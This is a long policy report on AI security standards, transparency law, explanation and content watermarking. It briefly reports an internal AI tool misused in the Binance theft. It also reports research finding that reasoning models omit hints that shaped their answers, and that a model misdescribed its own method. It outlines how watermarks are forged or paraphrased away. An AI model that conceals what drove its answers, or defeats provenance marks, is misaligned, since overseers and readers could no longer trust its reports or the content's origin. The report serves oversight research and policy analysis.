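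Defining a security level by the attackers it should stop makes a vague promise easier to examine. In the July 2023 White House commitments, the companies promised to protect unreleased weights with cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders, but didn't specify how capable an outside attacker those defences should stop. Later commitments are more specific. When Anthropic applied its "ASL-3" protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state groups, but not the most capable state attackers. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 used RAND's levels to recommend more security for models that could speed up or automate AI research than for those that help with cyberattacks. Signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must name the attackers their security is meant to stop, including outside non-state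 groups and insiders.

None of these commitments includes protection against a determined effort by a major state, although such states may have the strongest reasons to steal a frontier model. Outsiders also find it hard to check whether a company has reached the security level it claims, because publishing details of its defences would help attackers.

### The ETSI standard and NIST's guidance

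The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has already finished a broader standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223), which it adopted on 8 December 2025 and published the same month. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* notes that the standard builds on British and American guidelines and a British government code of practice. Its thirteen principles cover a system from design to disposal.

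| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities |
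| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

prEN 18282 covers particular attacks in depth, while ETSI assigns duties to everyone who builds or runs a system. A hospital that used the triage tool would have to train its staff in AI security, test the tool before using it and keep logs. Developers must record where public training data came from, because they are likely to discover poisoning only after training, if at all. They must also apply "proportionate protections" to weights that could be confidential. Developers and operators must both limit a system's permissions on other systems to what it needs to work, which is probably the most useful of these rules against prompt injection.

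Other provisions of EN 304 223 are weaker. It recommends independent security testing but does not require it. Operators may also consider cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance" when choosing controls, so a hospital might accept risks that its patients would not. Following the standard brings no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission has not cited it. However, companies can use it now, while prEN 18282 is still a draft.

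Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible, told the trade press that organisations can have "full confidence" in AI systems that are secure by design (Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*). The committee is more cautious in its text, warning that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after operators apply controls.

In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary. In March 2025 the agency updated *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which catalogues attacks and defences and classifies the attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It treats prompt injection as a separate class and discusses the limits of the known defences. In December 2025 NIST released a preliminary draft of a "Cyber AI Profile", which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. The profile covers securing AI systems, using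 AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI, but like the earlier document it sets no pass mark.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one of the company's own AI tools contributed to the theft. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report.

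The attack began in June, when one of Binance's wallet engineers searched online for a developer tool and downloaded a copy that had been tampered with. The company noticed, gave him a new computer and changed his credentials, but by then the attackers knew who his colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews with a company that didn't exist, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

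On 20 October the attackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. They emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes, then moved on to other currencies. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials, according to Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*.

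In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element in the hack. He says the other steps were familiar, including a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. "None of it required a model," he said. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research and deceive their targets. Both views can be right, since the attackers may have used AI for work they could have done without it.

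Segal's reading fits the published facts, but they don't show how the attackers misused the tool. The attackers may have injected instructions into something it read, or logged in as the engineer and used access the tool already had. The theft is therefore not evidence about prompt injection, but it does show why an internal AI tool needs the same scrutiny as an employee with powerful access rights. If the tool could reach colleagues' computers, anyone who controlled one engineer's account might be able to reach them too. ETSI's rule on permissions addresses this risk, though the published account doesn't show whether the tool had more access than it needed.

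Most of the other failures lie outside prEN 18282 because they concern conventional security. A provider could follow every clause of that standard and still have its model weights stolen through a fake job interview. Segal's recommendations, which have little to do with AI, are to run unknown code only on a disposable virtual machine and to promise employees in advance that they won't be punished for reporting a mistake made while job hunting. Without that promise, an engineer who suspects that a coding test was malicious has a reason to keep quiet.

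## Transparency: what is disclosed, to whom and in what form

A hospital can't see how the provider of its triage tool tested it or protected the training images, and patients can see even less. Both depend on what the provider tells them, but they make different decisions, so a document that helps one may be useless to the other.

| Reader | Duty | Document | Decision it should make possible |
|---|---|---|---|
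| Person dealing with a system | AI Act, Article 50(1) | Notice that it is an AI | Whether to carry on, check the answers or ask for a person |
| Deployer | AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions for use | Whether to buy the system, and for whom to use it |
| Regulator or assessor | AI Act, Articles 11 and 53 | Technical documentation | Whether the system or model complies with the law |
| Public | California's SB 53; AI Act, Article 53 | Safety framework, system card, summary of training data | Whether to rely on the company, and whether the law needs changing |

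### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Since August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, from the first exchange at the latest. Providers may leave out the notice where a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that the system is an AI, and the Act exempts some systems used to detect crime. Marking generated images and text is a separate duty.

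A chatbot that answered patients' questions about their X-rays would need a notice, but the hospital's triage tool does not because it never interacts with patients. Someone whose X-ray waited in the ordinary queue might never learn that software had helped to leave it there. From December 2027, deployers will have to tell people when a system listed in Annex III, such as one that scores loan applications, helps to make a decision about them. That duty doesn't cover a tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

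AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make the notice harder to deliver. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists agents that Article 50 covers, such as customer-service agents that process refunds and sales agents that write to potential customers. Such an agent may write from an employee's email account, and its provider doesn't control what the deployer puts in the signature.

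The notice does not include an error rate or the name of anyone accountable. It helps patients only if they can act on it, for example by asking for a nurse.

### Instructions for the hospital

Article 13 obliges the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions that deployers can understand. For the triage tool, this duty starts in August 2028, and the European standard on transparency is still a draft. The instructions would have to cover, among other things:

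- the intended purpose, such as adult chest X-rays, and foreseeable circumstances in which the tool could cause harm;
- its accuracy, with the metrics behind the figure, and where appropriate its performance on particular groups;
- the input it needs, such as images from named scanner models;
- how to interpret a flag and oversee the tool;
- maintenance, updates and the collection of logs.

The hospital could use the declared sensitivity and specificity to estimate how many false alarms to expect, then decide whether it has enough doctors to deal with them.

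Public documentation has been much less detailed than this. Fehr and colleagues, in *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024), scored what the makers of 14 radiology products certified for the EU market had published about them. The median score was 29% and the highest was 61%, with large gaps in the information about training data and limits on use. Makers may tell their customers more, but a hospital needs the information while it is still comparing products.

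If a general-purpose model writes the tool's explanations, Article 53 requires the model's provider to document its capabilities and limitations for companies that build on it. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. Nannini and colleagues stress that the law treats the model and the system built on it as separate, with separate duties for each. The tool's provider therefore can't meet Article 13 by forwarding the model's documentation, which probably doesn't mention X-rays.

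### The file that regulators can request

The technical documentation for a high-risk system covers the design choices, the origin of the data, the test reports and the risk management, and the provider must keep it for ten years. Authorities can demand the file, but must protect any trade secrets in it. Providers of general-purpose models keep a similar file for the Commission's AI Office, which records how they trained the model and how much computing power and energy they used. The EU's code of practice includes a standard form for this file.

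An assessor could use the file to check whether the X-rays in the accuracy test came from hospitals that supplied no training images. But for most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system, so outsiders might not read the file until something has gone wrong.

### Published frameworks and California's SB 53

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and system cards, which report the tests run on a particular model and their results. Companies began publishing both voluntarily, but California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, now requires much of their content.

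The law follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Its main publication duties fall on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must:

- publish a safety framework and comply with it, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days;
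- publish a report no later than the release of each new model, with its intended uses, summaries of the risk assessments and their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

A system card that contains the required information counts as the report. The summaries on internal use stay confidential. These summaries may matter a great deal because a company can use a powerful model for months before releasing it.

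SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A hospital that wants to know how often a model misdescribes X-rays may not find the answer in the documents the law requires.

SB 53 doesn't prescribe any particular standard for the disclosures, as an analysis for the California Assembly noted. The framework Anthropic published in December 2025 covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, with tiers of capability for each, but another company could publish something much vaguer. Doing so might reduce its legal risk. SB 53 binds a company to its own framework and prohibits materially false statements about following it, and the Attorney General can enforce a precise threshold more easily than a promise to consider appropriate safeguards.

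The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the law in *Trust but Verify* (2026) as a first step that produces evidence for later policy, but they also want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Both see shortcomings in the state's ability to check companies. SB 53 gives outsiders more information but few ways to verify it.

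SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 despite President Trump's executive order against state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported, and it remains in force. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at model development and would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Nobody has formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

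### How much companies disclose

The best-known measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have compiled since 2023. They give a company one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies, such as disclosing the computing power behind a model. For the latest edition, from December 2025, seven companies submitted reports on their main models and the researchers prepared reports on six others, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

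*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average company score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models after release, and the effects of that use. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosures about how they build their models (Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*), perhaps because business customers ask for this information.

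Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, because the researchers revised the indicators in 2025 and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. However, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* also describes significant declines at individual companies, including Meta, which went from 60 to 31. It is therefore believable that transparency fell, but the 18-point drop is not a precise measure of how much. The index also counts what a company discloses without testing the quality of its model, so a company with a dangerous but thoroughly documented model could score well. The 2025 edition came out before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether that law has helped.

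The OECD runs a voluntary alternative, the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, which grew out of a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Organisations answer questions on seven themes, including risk assessment, security and governance, and the OECD publishes the answers. Its first analysis, in September 2025, covered twenty organisations, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The twenty represent the largest American developers well but are a small share of the industry. Companies mostly describe their own practices, so readers can learn that two companies both do red-teaming but not which does it better.

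### Explaining a single decision

A system card describes a model in general, so a patient who wants to know why a triage tool left a particular X-ray unflagged needs an explanation of that result. The law treats explanation separately from disclosure.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that data protection law entitled the customer to learn which procedure and principles were actually applied to the customer's data. A formula alone would not be enough, because few people could follow it, but it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it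 to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation for many decisions made with Annex III systems.

An explanation such as "you would have passed with €300 more income a month" gives the customer something to correct or contest, but it doesn't show that the rule is fair or that the score predicts anything.

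For images, the usual explanation of an AI tool's output is a heat map of the areas that most influenced it. Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven ways of making such maps for chest X-rays, and all of them located the findings less accurately than radiologists did. Even a map that highlights the correct lung doesn't show whether the tool responded to a collapsed lung or to the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A tool that relies on tubes will miss the untreated patients who need help most.

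Language models can explain themselves in words, which is more convincing but not necessarily more accurate. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn at school.

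Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, but the working can omit things that influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and measuring how often models that switched to the hinted answer mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. These are old models, and the hints were simple enough to use without writing anything down. When METR repeated the experiment in August 2025 with hints that took substantial reasoning to use, the written reasoning nearly always revealed them. Written reasoning therefore seems most informative when the model needs it to reach the answer, and least informative about biases that can change the answer without it.

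The triage tool's one-sentence explanation is even weaker evidence. If one model flags the X-ray and another writes the explanation, the explanation reflects the second model's reading of the image and can't show why the first model flagged it. The provider could test whether the two are connected by covering the area the explanation mentions and checking whether the flag disappears.

### Redaction and graded access

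Some safety information is dangerous to publish. A detailed account of a test on pathogens, for example, could help someone make a pathogen. Other information is commercially valuable. In late 2025 xAI sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013, a law on disclosing training data. Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, calls the dispute a constitutional clash.

SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security if published. Companies must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the full text for five years. But the company initially decides what to remove, and the remaining text can mislead readers even if it is true.

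Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 gave different details in its public and private versions. The public version acknowledged that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was true, but a reader would have imagined a wider margin. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

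Under graded access, the public gets a summary while a few vetted people see the evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. The company reasoned that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, but that evaluators could see it and share their evidence and conclusions.

Outside evaluators vary in how much evidence they can share. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, a member of its staff, listed the redactions, which included details of a checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. None affected the conclusions. For a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR saw five passages that were left out of the public version (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic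 in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

The subjects differed, so this isn't proof that companies are becoming more secretive. When a study examines how fast a company's research is moving, the numbers that show risk are largely trade secrets too. METR had also secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

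Outsiders still can't check METR's reasoning. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that they should need to trust only evaluators' honesty, not their judgement on hard scientific questions. Cotra works at METR, so this is partly a demand on her own employer. She gives three reasons for publishing the evidence: competitors can copy safety methods that work, scientists with no stake in a company's success can join the argument, and everyone can see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly.

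Her first reason conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting, since a competitor that learns how a company trains its models more safely may also learn how to train them faster. Her third reason seems the strongest, because if nobody else sees the evidence, a company that picks a lenient evaluator gets the same clean summary as one that picks a strict one.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would accept the redactions in order to get the report, but suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. Elected officials, whom voters can remove, would then see the evidence. It would also help to give a second team of evaluators the same access and to set a date for lifting each redaction, since computing figures become less useful to rivals as they age. Graded access with such conditions is better than publishing everything or nothing, though for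 now the public has to take METR's most important judgements on trust.

### Whether disclosure creates trust

Evidence from narrower settings gives little support to the California legislature's declaration in SB 53 that greater transparency can advance public trust.

Few patients are likely to open a system card, because most people don't read long documents. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked the browsing of about 48,000 households and found that only one or two in every thousand software shoppers opened the licence agreement.

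Short notices do change behaviour, but often by reducing trust. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A chatbot that didn't say it was a machine sold as well as experienced staff. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%, because customers considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reported thirteen experiments in which people who disclosed that they had used AI for their work were trusted less than people who didn't mention it. People whose AI use was exposed by others were trusted even less, so disclosure was still safer for anyone likely to be found out.

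Extra detail can cancel the benefit of a short explanation. In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec gave students on an online course different amounts of information about how software had calculated their grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the process more when they were given a short account of how it worked, but not when they also saw the raw scores.

Disclosure can still be useful. If O'Neill is right that people should trust only those who deserve it, a notice works when it makes customers more wary of a bad chatbot. In the sales study, though, customers turned away from a chatbot that performed as well as experienced staff. They knew it was a chatbot but not how well it worked. A better experiment would give hospital buyers the instructions for a good tool and a poor one, and count how many chose the good one.

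The public mostly relies on others to read long documents. A journalist or researcher who finds that a system card contradicts a company's advertising can warn millions of people who will never read the card.

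## Information integrity: labels, watermarks and reliable answers

AI creates two problems for the information people receive. They may not know that a picture, recording or text was generated or altered with AI, and a company's system card won't help them determine whether a particular video is real. An AI system may also give them a false or badly sourced answer. Labels help only with the first problem, because a chatbot's wrong answer can be correctly labeled as AI-generated.

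The UN treats both the labelling of AI-generated content and the reliability of AI answers as matters of information integrity. Secretary-General António Guterres launched its *Global Principles for Information Integrity* in June 2024. The five principles are societal trust and resilience, healthy incentives, public empowerment, independent media, and transparency and research. They include recommendations for technology companies, advertisers, news media and governments, but they are not binding and do not set an acceptable error rate for detectors or chatbots.

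### Three ways to find out where content came from

Suppose a video circulates that appears to show a hospital's chief radiologist saying the triage tool has killed patients, and the hospital says the video is fake. A journalist could look for a signed record or a watermark, or run a detector that judges the video by its style.

The main standard for signed records of a file's origin comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes a statement about how it made the file. It adds a hash, a short code computed from the content that changes if the content does, and signs both with a secret cryptographic key. Verification software later recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the holder of that key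 signed the statement and nobody has changed the file since.

A signed record of an image's origin can still be false. In 2025 a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an image that it had not captured, and Nikon revoked its certificates. Records also get lost, because screenshots don't copy them and many websites remove them. When The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight social platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin.

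A watermark is part of the content itself, such as a faint pattern in the pixels or a bias in word choice, so it can survive a screenshot. A company's detector normally works only on that company's watermarks.

Style detectors work without the AI developer's help, but they can only estimate whether a text is AI-generated. Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of the essays as AI-generated. Newer detectors seem much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that the best commercial detector made almost no errors on medium and long passages. But a student accused because of a detector's result can't check it against a signature or key, and each new model may write differently.

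| Tool | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record | A named key holder made this statement about the file, and the file is unchanged | Nothing about origin, since the record may never have existed or somebody may have removed it |
| Watermark | A particular generator very probably produced at least part of the content | Only that the detector didn't find this generator's mark |
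| Style detector | The content resembles known AI output | The content resembles human work |

None of the three shows whether the content is true. A genuine recording can mislead, and an AI-generated diagram can be accurate.

### A text watermark, step by step

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a scheme that is now mainly of historical interest but shows how text can carry a hidden mark. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every token in its vocabulary a score. The watermark changes that process in four steps:

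1. Software combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a random-looking number.
2. That number divides the vocabulary into a favoured "green" list and a "red" list.
3. The software adds a fixed amount to the score of every green token.
4. The model picks its next token using the adjusted scores, and the process starts again with new lists.

If a green word and a red word would otherwise be equally likely, adding 2 to the green word's score makes the model pick it about 88% of the time. If a red word is 99.9% certain to come next, as "Obama" might be after "Barack", the model still picks it about 99% of the time. The watermark therefore shows up where several words could plausibly come next.

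To check a text, the detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens, G, among the total, T. If γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green, then

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the excess of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance departure. For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token. If half the vocabulary is green, a text of 200 words would contain about 100 green words by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If the detector finds 130, z is 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. Fewer than 2 in 100,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

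Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest declaring a watermark when z is above 4, which should wrongly flag about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. At that rate, universities that checked a million honest essays would wrongly accuse about 30 students. The real number could be higher because repeated phrases are counted each time they appear and the z-test is only approximate. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the z-test produces more false positives than expected.

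In the original experiment, 200-token passages from a small open model contained about 160 green tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages. The ones it missed were mostly predictable text, such as passages the model had memorised. A standard consent form would be hard to watermark because its wording is also predictable.

Light editing doesn't remove the mark. In a strict version of the scheme that never uses red tokens, an attacker who knows the key and changes 200 of 1,000 tokens still leaves a z-score of about 6.3. A paraphrase changes far more, and another model can write one in seconds. Each list depends on the previous word, so a marked word counts reliably only if the word before it is also unchanged. In the table, the paraphrase leaves 40% of these word pairs intact.

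| Text | Words | Green words | Expected by chance | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 130 | 100 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Short extract | 40 | 26 | 20 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Paraphrase | 200 | 112 | 100 | 7.1 | 1.7 |
| Long paraphrase | 1,200 | 672 | 600 | 17.3 | 4.2 |

The extract has the same share of green words as the original, 65%, but a human could easily reach that share by chance in 40 words. The watermark is easier to detect in longer texts because the excess of green words grows in proportion to the number of words, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. In a follow-up study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues could still detect the watermark after people had thoroughly paraphrased the text, but they needed about 800 tokens on average.

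Attackers can also forge a watermark. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) spent less than $50 on queries to work out enough of several schemes' hidden rules that they could make other text pass as watermarked more than 80% of the time. Someone could use this method to discredit a genuine statement, so a watermark is strong evidence of origin but not proof.

### What companies have deployed

Google has put its SynthID watermark into images, audio, video and text from its models. Dathathri and colleagues (2024) tested the text version on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, and users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. OpenAI attaches C2PA records to the images it generates, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that it had held back a working text watermark. This was partly because nearly a third of the users it surveyed said they would use ChatGPT less if its text were watermarked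 and a rival's were not. A watermarking duty that applies to every provider removes that reason for waiting.

Open-weight models are a bigger gap in watermarking, because someone who runs a model on their own computer can usually delete the few lines of code that add the mark. A fraudster can therefore avoid watermarks altogether, so the marks will mostly identify content from people who had no reason to hide that it was AI-generated.

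### Article 50 and the marking code

The EU AI Act divides the duty to label AI-generated content between providers and deployers. Under Article 50(2), providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt, though DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) notes that nobody has drawn a precise line between retouching a photograph and manipulating it.

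Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, meaning AI-made or altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The notice must not spoil an evidently satirical or artistic work. The fine for breaching either paragraph is up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

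Both paragraphs took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of generators that were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking output, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The extension did not cover deployers (Morgan Lewis, 2026), so a company that published an unlabelled deepfake in September was breaking the law. Content already in circulation before August does not need to be marked retroactively.

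The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, turns these duties into instructions. Providers that sign it promise to:

- use two layers for most content, a digitally signed record and an invisible watermark;
- watermark plain text longer than 200 tokens, which can't carry a record;
- offer a free detector, although small providers may charge heavy users, and the text detector may be limited to verified experts such as journalists and researchers;
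- preserve marks that other companies' tools have added, where feasible;
- make their watermark detectors work with one another's by 2 February 2027.

The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news media, says no other technology fits the code's description of a signed record. IPTC also says the February deadline matters because fact-checkers currently have to upload an image to each company's detector in turn.

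Using both layers makes sense because they fail in different ways. A screenshot that loses the record may keep the watermark. The code requires signatories to show "low" error rates but sets no maximum, and signatories use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. The experts made style detectors optional because they judged them not yet mature enough to meet the Act's requirements.

For visible labels, the code offers a free icon with the letters "AI". Deployers may add "generated" or "modified". The experts state that the label shows the origin of content, not its trustworthiness.

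Signing the code is voluntary, but the European Commission and the member states' AI Board have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance. Companies that don't sign must justify their own methods to each authority. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories for the providers' section, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Midjourney and xAI are not on the list but must still obey Article 50.

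The editorial exemption is the weakest part of the law. It is reasonable when a newspaper editor checks an AI-written draft and takes responsibility for it, because readers then know whom to hold accountable. But a website that publishes 500 AI-written articles a day could claim the same exemption by naming an editor who only glances at each one. DLA Piper advises publishers to keep records of who reviewed a text and under what policy, and an authority would need those records to tell the two cases apart.

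### California and China

California and China each divide the duties differently. A later law, AB 853, delayed the start of California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 from January to 2 August 2026. China's labelling measures have applied since September 2025.

| | EU, Article 50 | California, AI Transparency Act | China, labelling measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 August 2026; 2 December for older generators | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
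| Hidden mark | Audio, images, video and text | Audio, images and video from generators with over a million monthly users | Information in the file's metadata |
| Visible label | Deployers label deepfakes and some text | Generators must offer users the option | Services label content that could confuse the public, including text |
| Social platforms | No duty under Article 50 to check for marks | Large ones must detect and show provenance data from January 2027 | Must check for marks and label posts |

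Starting in 2028, California will also require makers of new cameras and phones to offer a signed record. This could help the radiologist in the fake video more than any mark on AI content, because she could show that her own recordings are genuine.

Chinese platforms must label a post as AI-generated if its metadata identifies it that way, as possibly AI-generated if only the user does, and as suspected if the platform finds other signs. Of the three systems, this one has the most complete coverage, because most people see content on a platform and not where it was made. But the "suspected" label relies on the kind of guess that the European experts judged immature, and platforms can mistakenly apply it to posts that users wrote or filmed entirely themselves.

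### When the AI's own answer is wrong

An Ofcom survey found that one in five Britons use AI to access news (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*).

The largest study of the quality of AI assistants' answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which represents public broadcasters. Twenty-two of them, in 18 countries and 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", came from real audiences. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and separation of fact from opinion, and for whether they wrongly added opinions in a broadcaster's name.

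They found that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead the reader. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
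| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

In one case, Gemini answered a question about Elon Musk with lines from a satirical programme on Radio France, presented them as fact, and linked to an unrelated video from The Telegraph. Assistants did worst on fast-moving stories. 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. Part of the reason may be that benchmarks reward guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue.

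The 45% figure covers more than false answers, since the figure for accuracy problems was 20%. The questions asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which few ordinary users do and which probably led to more sourcing errors. The broadcasters who judged the answers are also in dispute with the assistants' makers over the use of their content. Still, Gemini's rate of sourcing problems was three times that of the next worst assistant under the same conditions, and a biased panel would not easily produce that difference.

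The models tested are now old. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with a significant issue had already fallen from 51% in its first study to 37% in this one. The EBU wanted to repeat the research regularly, but no full repeat seems to have appeared. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

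Smaller studies suggest that the problem has mostly changed rather than disappeared. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get facts right but fail on context and judgement. These failures can subtly legitimise conspiracy theories, and they are harder to count than factual errors such as wrong dates.

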